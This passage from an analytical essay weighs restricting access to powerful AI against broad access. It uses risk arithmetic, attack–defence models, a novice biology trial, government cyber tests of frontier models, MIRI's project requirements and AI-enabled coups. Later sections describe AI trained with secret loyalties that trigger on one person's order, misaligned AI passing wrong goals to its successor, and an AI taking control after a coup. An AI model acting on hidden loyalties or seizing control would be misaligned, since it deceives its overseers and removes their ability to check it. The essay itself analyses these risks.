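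In the weak version, the public gets the system but not yet its dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how this can work. TechCentral reports that both use the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. The weak version deprives the public of much less and gives the controlling group less power over everyone else. It requires a way to separate dangerous abilities from useful ones, which is hard in computer security. It also won't work for long on a model with open weights if users can remove the safeguards.

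Some opponents of the stronger versions would accept this one. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) objects to restricting advanced AI to "the blessed few", because rule by a small unelected group would be a bad future even for people who were materially well off. But the essay accepts narrow safety restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. Anthropic took a similar position in July 2026. It opposed a ban on open-weights models and asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for dangers in computer security, biology and alignment. The length of any delay would depend on the test results.

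All three versions let the controlling group go on using its own system, and *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) argues that the danger of a takeover starts with this internal use. For example, a company might use a misaligned AI to design its successor, which inherits the wrong goals, and by the time anyone considers a public release, it may be too late to intervene. Delaying only the release also lets private AI get further ahead of anything the public has seen, so society has less chance to react. The post tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow down development and their own use.

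This seems right about misalignment and the concentration of power, but it is less persuasive about misuse. According to the same post, a delay would probably reduce misuse in the near term, though its effect over one to five years is unclear. An advocate of delay could accept the recommendation and restrict internal use as well, but the controlling group would then lose much of the speed that keeps it ahead of its rivals.

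### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate how the premises interact. Suppose the acute risk period lasts three years and broad access carries a 3% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of surviving all three years is $0.97^3$, or 91.3%, which leaves a risk of 8.7%. Under restriction, suppose misuse and accidents carry a risk of 1% a year and the danger that the controlling group seizes power adds 0.5%, for a total of 1.5% a year. The chance of surviving is then $0.985^3$, or 95.6%, which leaves a risk of 4.4%, about half the risk under broad access.

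Changing a single assumption can remove that advantage. For simplicity, the table sets the risk to zero after the period ends, except in the last row, where the danger of a seizure of power lasts as long as the restriction does.

| Case | Yearly risk | Years | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad access | 3% | 3 | 8.7% |
| Restriction | 1.5% | 3 | 4.4% |
| Restriction, with a 2% yearly risk of a seizure of power | 3% | 3 | 8.7% |
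| Broad access that builds defences quickly | 3% | 1 | 3.0% |
| Restriction that makes the period last twice as long | 1.5% | 6 | 8.7% |
| Restriction that fails after one year | 1.5%, then 3% | 3 | 7.3% |
| Restriction that continues for ten years too long | 1.5%, then 0.5% | 13 | 9.1% |

Restriction loses its whole advantage if the risk of a seizure of power is 2% a year rather than 0.5%. Nobody has measured that risk, and thoughtful people could easily disagree about it by more than a factor of four. The comparison also depends heavily on how bad a seizure of power would be. It counts in the table as equal to any other catastrophe, but Alexander thought in 2015 that it didn't belong on the same scale as extinction. Someone who considers it half as bad as the other catastrophes would tolerate a risk of up to 4% a year before preferring broad access.

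The length of the period matters just as much. If millions of people with powerful AI found and fixed weaknesses fast enough to end the danger in one year, broad access would be safer than restriction even at twice the yearly risk. At that level of risk, the two policies are equally safe if the period under broad access lasts about a year and a half. This is a serious difficulty for the argument, because broad access could be more dangerous in every year of the period and still carry less total risk than restriction.

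In this example, a restriction that fails after one year saves only 1.4 percentage points, and one that continues for a decade after the danger has passed is worse than broad access from the start. Anyone who supports restriction for safety therefore has a strong reason to want a clear rule for ending it.

A more general rule comes from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which asks when to switch on a superintelligent system that grows safer while people wait. The same reasoning applies to opening access. Let $q(t)$ be the chance that all goes well if access opens at time $t$, and let $h$ be the yearly hazard while everyone waits. The chance of surviving the wait and then the opening is

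$$q(t)\,e^{-ht}.$$

This is highest when $q'(t)/q(t) = h$, provided that the gains from waiting shrink over time. The group should wait as long as the proportional increase in the chance of a safe opening from another year is greater than the risk of waiting that year. With the figures above, opening now has a 91.3% chance of going well, so waiting a year at a risk of 1.5% is worthwhile only if it raises that chance above 92.7%.

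In the model, if the hazard of waiting never falls below some fixed level above zero, opening access eventually offers better odds of survival than continuing to wait, even if opening is very dangerous. Survival therefore can't justify a permanent restriction unless the restricted world itself becomes very safe.

The case for waiting also depends heavily on whose interests count. Suppose, as an extreme case, that broad access would immediately end all deaths from age and disease, that restriction would prevent none of them, and that any catastrophe would kill everyone. At Bostrom's rate of almost 1% a year, nearly 3% of the people alive today would die during a three-year delay, but the delay would lower everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by 4.3 percentage points. Waiting would therefore be slightly better for people alive today. The case for waiting would be stronger if the benefits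 of access were smaller or slower to arrive, and someone who also cared about future generations would wait for a much smaller reduction in risk.

### Altman and Alexander in 2026

By 2026, Altman and Alexander had each softened his position. In *Our principles*, published that April, Altman (2026) still wrote that power should be held "in a decentralized way by people" and that OpenAI's goal was to put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. But under adaptability, the last of his five principles, he said he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He also expected periods when it would need to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to make sure they had solved serious safety problems before it went further.

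Altman accepts part of the argument for delay in OpenAI's 2026 principles. He grants that broad access might have to give way to safety for a time, but he speaks of giving up *some* empowerment and doesn't say who would decide when such a period had begun or ended. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, called for public standards on when a model is safe to release. The 2026 principles contain no such standard, although they say that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes. In *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, The Decoder interpreted the passage on adaptability as OpenAI reserving the right to change course.

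Altman's preferred strategy is "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases each new level of ability so that society can adapt before the next arrives. In effect, he is betting that access shortens the dangerous period. He says OpenAI's early worry about releasing GPT-2's weights was misplaced. That is some evidence for the bet, but GPT-2 was far too weak to cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI has since both supported broad access and delayed it. In July 2026 it signed an open letter in favour of open weights, although most of its own models are closed, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted. In September it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh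 that against unauthorised behaviour.

The open letter, titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) in Microsoft's copy, argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic, which didn't sign, replied that open weights might help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology. The letter also prompted Alexander to return to the subject, and he declared himself neutral. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he explained that he and others had opposed OpenAI's original plan because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone who obtained one run a leading laboratory. But advanced AI takes enormous computing power to train. Someone who downloads a model today can use it but can't easily improve it, so Dr. Amoral could copy Dr. Good's latest system without being able to build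 the next one.

Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the leading companies learn to align their AI, which nobody yet knows how to do, he thinks those systems will have six months to warn people about dangerous open models and help prepare for them.

Alexander finds misuse more troubling, but expects it to come with warnings. AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and a government that has just seen an AI-assisted anthrax attack kill two people will react fiercely. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready, so people have to prepare for a takeover in advance. Safety advocates have limited political influence, and Alexander would rather they used it to prevent a takeover than to seek a ban on open weights, which they would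 probably fail to get. He also thinks supporters of open weights have a point, because owning a model outright might help people stay independent of a few large companies.

Alexander acknowledges the main gap in this reasoning. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there may be no attempted attack between AI doubling the danger and AI increasing it a thousandfold. He thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that a wave of hacking will alarm governments in any case.

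A ban prompted by an attack would stop new releases, but people who had already downloaded the model behind the attack would still have it. If abilities grow in small steps, that model might be dangerous enough to frighten a government but not to cause a catastrophe, and Alexander's approach could work. If a single release skipped several steps, the first warning and the catastrophe could come from the same model. This is a good reason to test models before publishing their weights, even for someone who shares Alexander's reluctance to campaign for a ban.

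## Does broad access make catastrophe more likely?

The argument for delay begins with the premise that broad access during the acute risk period raises the chance of catastrophe. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose each user has a chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and users act independently. The chance that at least one of $N$ users causes one is then

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$, the chance that any one user causes a catastrophe in a given year, is one in a million, the total risk is 0.005% a year with fifty users and 9.5% with 100,000. Nobody knows the true value of $p$, and the risk from broad access depends heavily on it.

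| Users | Yearly risk if $p$ is one in a million | Yearly risk if $p$ is one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005% | 0.00005% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 63% |

When $p$ is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product $Np$. If each user is a hundred times less dangerous, a developer can admit a hundred times as many users at about the same overall risk.

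*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) applies this reasoning to engineered plagues. Over eight years, almost 180,000 people each wrote five or more scientific articles involving genetic techniques. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses that count and assumes that each person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation. Civilisation would then have a median lifespan of 3.8 years. $Np$ would have to stay below about 0.0007 a year for the median to be at least 1,000 years.

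The 3.8-year figure is hard to believe as a description of the present, because at that level of danger humanity would have had only about a one-in-six chance of surviving any ten years. The calculation assumes that anyone with sophisticated knowledge of genetics could make such a plague, but the 2017 paper says that far fewer people engineer organisms. A tool that gave the other specialists the missing skills would make the assumption more realistic, and people fear that AI could do this.

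The risk also depends more on the most dangerous users than on the average one. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, a civilization's median lifespan is 251 years if 2,755 actors each have a one-in-a-million annual chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chance for just one of them rises to 15%, the median falls to 4.2 years. Denying access to a few very dangerous people could therefore achieve most of what a general restriction would, if developers could identify them.

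### Where the formula misleads

People without access to powerful AI still have textbooks and the internet, so some of them could cause a catastrophe anyway. Suppose 100,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing one each year without AI, and AI raises that chance by half. Giving them all access raises the total yearly risk from 9.5% to 13.9%, an increase of 4.4 percentage points. Comparing 100,000 users with only fifty would wrongly attribute nearly 14 points to broad access, because it leaves out the risk that the other 99,950 people pose without AI. Leaving out that risk is reasonable only for attacks that hardly anyone could carry out without AI.

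Users' chances of success aren't independent either. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a model can guide an amateur through a particular attack, and nobody knows whether it can. If it can, each user has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding each year. Otherwise, no user can succeed. Each user's chance is still one in a million on average. But with ten million users, the yearly risk of at least one success is about 10%, whereas the formula for independent users gives near certainty. This kind of dependence strengthens the argument for testing, because a developer that can find out before release whether the model can guide the attack can avoid most of the danger.

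Accidents caused by a misaligned model depend on one another even more strongly, because every copy has the same flaws. Outside users may therefore add little to the risk the developer already creates by using the model. They add more if the weights are open, because they can retrain the model and introduce new flaws. Dependence can also increase the danger, because a person who finds a method that works can post it online, which raises everyone else's $p$.

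The formula also leaves out users who defend against attacks. Going from 50 users to 100,000 lowers the total risk only if the extra defenders cut each user's chance of causing a catastrophe by a factor of more than 2,000. A reduction that large may be possible because one patch to a widely used program can stop thousands of attackers at once.

### The unilateralist's curse

A catastrophe can happen even if no one wants one. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all want the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If they all follow their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because the person who most overestimates its benefits can take it alone. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

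Suppose several developers have similar models, and publishing the weights would be harmful, with a value of $-1$ on some scale. Each developer estimates this value with an independent random error of standard deviation 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would publish by mistake about 16% of the time. Nobody can recall published weights, so with several developers the outcome depends on whichever is most optimistic. The chance that at least one publishes is 58% with five developers and 97% with twenty.

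Broad access creates the same problem among users. A well-meaning researcher might use a powerful model to make a virus more contagious in order to study it. If a thousand researchers can do this, the fact that most of them think it's a bad idea offers little protection, because only one has to go ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. If the five developers decided by majority vote, they would publish by mistake only about 3% of the time. If publication were good by the same margin, a majority would still approve it 97% of the time. The vote works because the developers err independently. It offers much less protection if they all share a mistaken theory or all stand to profit from release.

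*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes the common belief that the unilateralist's curse affects all agents, regardless of what they know about their own fallibility. Developers who understand the problem can demand better evidence before they act. In the example with twenty developers, each would have to require an estimate of at least about $+1.4$ to bring the chance of a mistaken release back down to 16%. The higher threshold helps only if nearly all of them adopt it.

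*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity. That is a serious objection to conformity as a general rule, since useful ideas have often started with someone who ignored the majority. The objection is weaker for irreversible steps, because people usually learn from a mistaken experiment by stopping it.

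### The balance between attack and defence

Whether defenders can offset the additional attackers depends on the offence–defence balance, or how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Some people measure it by what each side has to spend, others by how much damage attacks do or how often anyone is tempted to try one. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the aim is to move it further towards defence in either case. But decisions about access depend on which way wider access moves the balance.

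That direction can change as both sides invest more, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. Their main example is the search for zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has $V$ flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds and fixes $D$, each at random. The expected number of zero-days is

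$$A\left(1-\frac{D}{V}\right).$$

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If each finds 10, the attacker is left with an average of 9 that the defender missed, because the two rarely find the same ones. If each finds 50, the attacker is left with 25. That number falls to 9 if each finds 90, and to zero if both find them all. More investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

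Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps that an attacker can exploit by concentrating its forces, while a large enough army can cover the whole border. They expect the pattern wherever a defender can hold any single point by covering it fully and can eventually cover every point.

Missile defence probably doesn't work this way. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target. On average, two missiles get through if the ship fires ten interceptors at ten missiles, and twenty get through if it fires a hundred at a hundred. A ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors to change this, and they would get in one another's way.

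AI that searches for flaws increases both $A$ and $D$, so in the model, wide access to it could make things worse before it makes them better. But automated tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders from the start. The model also leaves out flaws added during the search. Programmers write new code every day, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

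The average number of zero-days can also be misleading. If each side finds 99 flaws out of 100 at random, the attacker has about one zero-day on average, but still has a 99% chance of having one. An attacker who needs only one way in is therefore hardly worse off until the defender has found almost every flaw. Well-protected systems have several layers of defence for this reason.

To reach the favourable end of the curve, defenders also have to make the investment. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that leading technology companies will probably spend what it takes, while many other organisations may not. Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument that if an AI finds more flaws the longer it runs, a system's owner has to spend more on searching than attackers will. A large software company can afford that, but a small hospital would need someone else to do the searching.

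Other assumptions can reverse the order. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) assumes that attackers use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to undermine the AI that defends a system. At first there is no defensive AI to undermine, and the defender may get more from each unit of investment than the attacker does. As the defender relies more on AI, attacks on that AI yield more, so the early advantage can shrink. Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve is therefore a reason to think that wide access could eventually favour defenders of software, but it doesn't show whether that point is near.

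### Patching software and protecting bodies

When a company fixes a flaw in its program, it can send the fix to millions of computers within days. Nobody can do this for the human body. Scientists have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or treatment, and a new disease may need its own. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* notes that there is still no cure or vaccine for the common cold.

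Defenders may be unable to prevent harm even if their AI is better than the attackers'. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts how proteins behave. A weaker model might be enough to design a poison, while finding the cure might be difficult even with a very strong one. If so, a developer that stays ahead of its rivals could still be unable to protect people from them.

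The difference between defending against cyberattacks and biological attacks is smaller in practice than in principle. Many organisations install software patches late or run old equipment that can't be patched. And medicine is only the last of several defences against a biological attack. Suppliers can screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and governments can control access to materials and equipment. These measures work against many pathogens at once, including ones that nobody has seen before. But they have to work before the attack, because they can't stop an infection that is already spreading from person to person.

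### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

The fear that AI will let amateurs make pathogens rests largely on tests in which models answer questions about biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence from a randomised trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a laboratory to work out by themselves how to do five tasks. The tasks included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. Together, the five tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

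One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, four people with AI succeeded (5.2%) and five without it did (6.6%), a difference well within chance. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

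AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, according to an analysis of all the tasks combined that was planned after the results were in. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells.

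AI may still have helped. The team had expected 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results do make a very large effect on these tasks unlikely, and they are strong evidence against the idea that any amateur with a chatbot in mid-2025 could do the work of a trained virologist.

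Even a modest effect could matter if enough people had access. Suppose, for illustration, that the factor of 1.4 applied to each person's chance of causing a catastrophe. In the example of 100,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each, the yearly risk would rise from 9.5% to 13.1%. At the top of the range, 2.6, it would be about 23%. But succeeding at a supervised exercise is much easier than building a working weapon. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into a single project, and AI might help more or less with those parts than with the tasks tested.

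The trial also leaves out trained biologists and novices using later models, both of whom matter for broad access. Trained biologists can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, and they may gain more from AI than novices do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for leading models, since both the models and people's skill with them keep improving. A model that stopped making errors in DNA sequences would remove one of the obstacles they found, although the user would still have to do the physical lab work.

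### Tests on simulated networks

Computer attacks need no laboratory skills, so a test can measure what an AI can do on its own. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to break in and take full control.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's multi-step network test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. It failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment,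 but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment.

The simulated networks were easier to attack than well-protected real ones because they had no staff defending them and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had been given access, but couldn't say how it would do against strong defences. The test probably understates the model's ability in one respect, because the model's results were still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing.

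These findings were soon out of date. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a month later a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but a developer that had based its access decision on models' failure to finish "Cooling Tower" would have had to reconsider within weeks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* adds that AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump, and neither the simulations nor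 the biology trial can show how dangerous the next model will be.

High test scores also don't necessarily lead to real-world harm. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. This is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about the longer run, because attackers need time to learn a new tool and the most damaging break-ins can go unnoticed for months.

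### The case for resilience

The strongest opponents of restriction accept that people will misuse AI, and argue that society should learn to withstand the misuse. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. A request for a persuasive email, for example, could be for marketing or for tricking an employee into giving away a password. Developers who try to prevent misuse within the model will either block many honest users or fail to stop determined attackers.

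Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where the attack happens. Email services can filter suspicious messages, browsers can block malicious sites, and suppliers can screen orders for materials that might go into a biological weapon. These measures also protect people from attackers who don't use AI, and they keep working if a restricted model leaks. A society that has relied on keeping the model secret has little else to protect it after a leak.

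Narayanan and Kapoor also think that defenders gain a great deal from AI. A company can examine its own systems more thoroughly than an outsider can, and fix what it finds. For example, Google added language models to its tools for "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. This turned up possible flaws that older methods had missed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers make models useless for finding flaws, honest defenders lose that help while serious attackers train their own models.

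Some historical evidence suggests that broad access can help defenders. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that fuzzing tools, which anyone could download, have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders made these tools a standard part of their work, and computer security improved. They admit that earlier transitions were painful. Self-spreading malware took the world by surprise, and 15-year-olds were able to bring down major online shops and search engines.

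The precedent is good evidence for security tools, but it has limits. Fuzzers mostly find flaws, and a person still has to turn a flaw into an attack, whereas AISI saw Mythos Preview carry out a whole attack. A society can also learn from a crashed shopping site, but learning the same way from a disease that killed a tenth of humanity would be unacceptable.

Broad access could bring in defenders whom a small group would overlook. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, mostly makers of widely used software. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says it was sensible to start with them, but he worries about medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' software. The model probably knows less about such systems, so an attacker with specialist knowledge could use it to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would miss. He writes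 that fifty companies can't replace the expertise of the whole research community. He wants access extended to academic researchers and specialists, though not to everyone, and wants Anthropic to publish much more about what the model can do, including how often it raises false alarms.

Schneier's concern shows that a system can be less safe when too few people use it, but not that safety keeps improving as the number of users grows from thousands of specialists to hundreds of millions of people. Most of those people will never look for a flaw in a pacemaker, but they still add to $N$.

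### Attacks that leave no time to adapt

Resilience takes time. Suppose that, with broad access, someone launches a certain kind of catastrophic attack with a yearly hazard $h$, until a defence is in place after $L$ years. The chance that the attack comes first is

$$1-e^{-hL}.$$

If $h$ is 10% a year and defenders need two weeks, the chance is about 0.4%. If they need a year, it is 9.5%, and if they need five years, 39%. Restricting access lowers $h$, and resilience shortens $L$, the time defenders need. When $hL$ is small, halving either has about the same effect, so neither is preferable in general. A software company that can publish a fix in two weeks may gain little from restriction, but people waiting five years for a vaccine and a way to deliver it might gain a great deal.

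The worst case is a technology that lets any small group cause mass destruction. Society might not survive the first attack to learn from it. Bostrom gives the example of biological tools so simple that anyone with basic training could kill millions. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* calls this kind of technology "easy nukes" and refers to the few people who would choose to use it as the "apocalyptic residual".

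Slow adoption of AI hurts defenders more than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take up AI gradually, because they have to test it and change how they work. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, but whatever delay there is falls mainly on defenders such as hospitals and power companies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to change its habits. They accept that restricting access might help against computer attacks in the short run, but they expect open models to catch up within months.

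Restricting access gains time, but this helps only if someone uses the time for vaccines, screening and repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that governments are drawn to restrictions partly because giving orders to a few companies is much easier than funding thousands of schools, hospitals and laboratories. If they are right, a government that restricts AI may feel less pressure to do the harder work, which would increase $L$.

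Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, and most of the measures they recommend, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help even if they were wrong about that. But they single out two, open models and wide availability of AI for defence, that could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. For now they advise governments to pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. That isn't possible with open weights because, unlike access to a hosted service, they can't be withdrawn once released.

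## Is control by a small group safer?

Even if broad access makes catastrophe more likely, restricting it also has dangers, because somebody has to control the AI while everyone else waits. The argument for delay assumes that this is safer. Whether it is depends on who has control, and some of the people who developed the argument were specific about the qualities those in control would need.

### The group the argument needs

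In 2017, MIRI published a chain of steps in which a "strategically adequate" project, which it later called "operationally adequate", would end the acute risk period. MIRI listed seven requirements for such a project: strong operational security, research closure, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, a security mindset, enough resources, and high priority for alignment work.

The post barely explained the list. A few weeks earlier, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had written a fuller version, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, for an AI researcher who asked him what a good project would look like. It became public only in 2022. Yudkowsky combined the security mindset and the alignment work into one "alignment mindset" and described several levels of performance for each requirement. The table gives his lowest level, which he called "token", and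 the level he considered adequate.

| Requirement | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in charge opposes aligning AGI or wants an AGI in every household | The whole board understands the danger, and accepts that technical leaders may stand ready to erase the AI to prevent its release |
| Research closure | Staff can keep a discovery secret, at some personal cost | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what their work requires |
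| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | A major government couldn't steal the code unnoticed without unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders don't openly praise dictatorship with themselves as dictator | Leaders put not destroying humanity first, and don't act on every idea that seems good to them |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that an AI won't automatically do what the boss wants | Someone able to devise deep new safety measures leads the technical work, with almost unlimited influence |
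| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

Yudkowsky wanted both closure, which keeps the staff from publishing, and operational security, which keeps outsiders from stealing the work. He expected that for at least a year the project would be unable to use its AGI safely, while a thief could strip out the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world. He thought that even a leak of the main ideas would let someone build a dangerous system with a tenth of the labour. The project he considered adequate therefore has guards, government-style background checks and a server room with no outside connection.

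MIRI said in a reply to *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that "trustworthy command" meant everyone in charge understands how hard and dangerous alignment is, and non-technical leaders can't interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project. This arrangement protects the world from a reckless board by making the technical leaders harder to overrule. That is defensible, since the power to stop an AI is much less dangerous than the power to run one, but it leaves open who would restrain the technical leaders.

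The commitment to the common good covers both people alive today and the very distant future. Yudkowsky cared about it because he expected that the operators of the first AGI would barely be able to control it, and would have to stop anyone else from running a powerful AGI without close supervision. Anything people wanted superhuman AI to do, such as enhancing human intelligence, would then need the permission of one command structure. If the people in command had bad values, he wrote, they could permanently ruin the future even though the AI did what it was told. Yudkowsky regards an AGI in every household as a disqualifying goal, but his warning about concentrated power is as strong as those of most opponents of restriction.

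Some of the requirements also conflict. Only a state can provide military-grade security, but Yudkowsky doubted that a project could obtain it without falling under a command he wouldn't trust.

MIRI judged in 2017 that no existing project met all the conditions, although it saw various ways one might. Yudkowsky complained that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no project to join. He thought DeepMind was closer than OpenAI, but rated both near the bottom on alignment mindset.

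Those verdicts are nine years old, and the people who gave them were judging the companies from outside. A more lasting problem is that outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a project passed today. An auditor can inspect locks and servers, but motives and judgement are harder to assess, and keeping research closed shuts out many of the people who might try. Yudkowsky believed that people without the alignment mindset often can't recognise it in others, and concluded that, in practice, a new project would more or less have to trust him or Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. He may well have been sincere, but this gives governments and everyone else no way to check a project for themselves.

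A project also has to meet all seven of MIRI's requirements. If it had an 80% chance of meeting each one, and these chances were independent, it would have only a 21% chance of meeting them all. They probably aren't independent, since a well-run organisation tends to do many things well, but even then the chance of meeting all seven couldn't exceed 80%.

### How exclusive access could lead to a coup

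Seizing a country by force or fraud usually takes the help of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to process them, and any of these people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could weaken this check. It could replace the people whose cooperation rulers need, it could have secret loyalties, and it could give a few people abilities that others lack.

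Suppose a plot needs 500 officials, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 99.3%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people have to know, the chance falls to 9.6%. Needing many accomplices is therefore a safeguard, by the same arithmetic that makes a large number of users dangerous. Five hundred copies of an AI don't replace that safeguard, because they all have the same training, so if one will go along with the plot, the others probably will too. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* gives the example of a data centre full of AI tax inspectors, none of which would leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents.

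An AI has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to serve one person while it appears to serve everybody. It might pass ordinary tests and behave differently only when that person gives an order. If the AI helped design its successor, it could pass the loyalty on. A senior engineer might be able to arrange this without the company's head knowing, so the head's good character is not enough to prevent it. Broad access would help only a little, because millions of people could chat with the system for years without triggering the hidden behaviour. Researchers who could examine the weights would have a better chance of finding it.

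Exclusive abilities are different, because the argument for delay requires them. In its strong version, the controlling group alone has the best AI for planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Even the weak version has a real drawback, because although it gives the public nearly all abilities, those it withholds, such as hacking, are among those a plotter would most want.

Broad access wouldn't remove the inequality, however. A citizen with a subscription can't match a company that runs a million copies of the same model, and *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* lists unequal computing power among the ways AI could create political inequality. Broad access would give courts, legislators and reporters a better chance of noticing that something was wrong. According to the essay, the legislature and the courts already adapt to AI much more slowly than the executive does,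 and they would fall further behind if they couldn't use the best systems.

A person who uses AI to stage a coup has to trust the AI. If the system is secretly misaligned, the plotter has given it weapons, surveillance and communications, and has removed the officials who might have resisted it. An attempted coup could therefore end with the AI in control.

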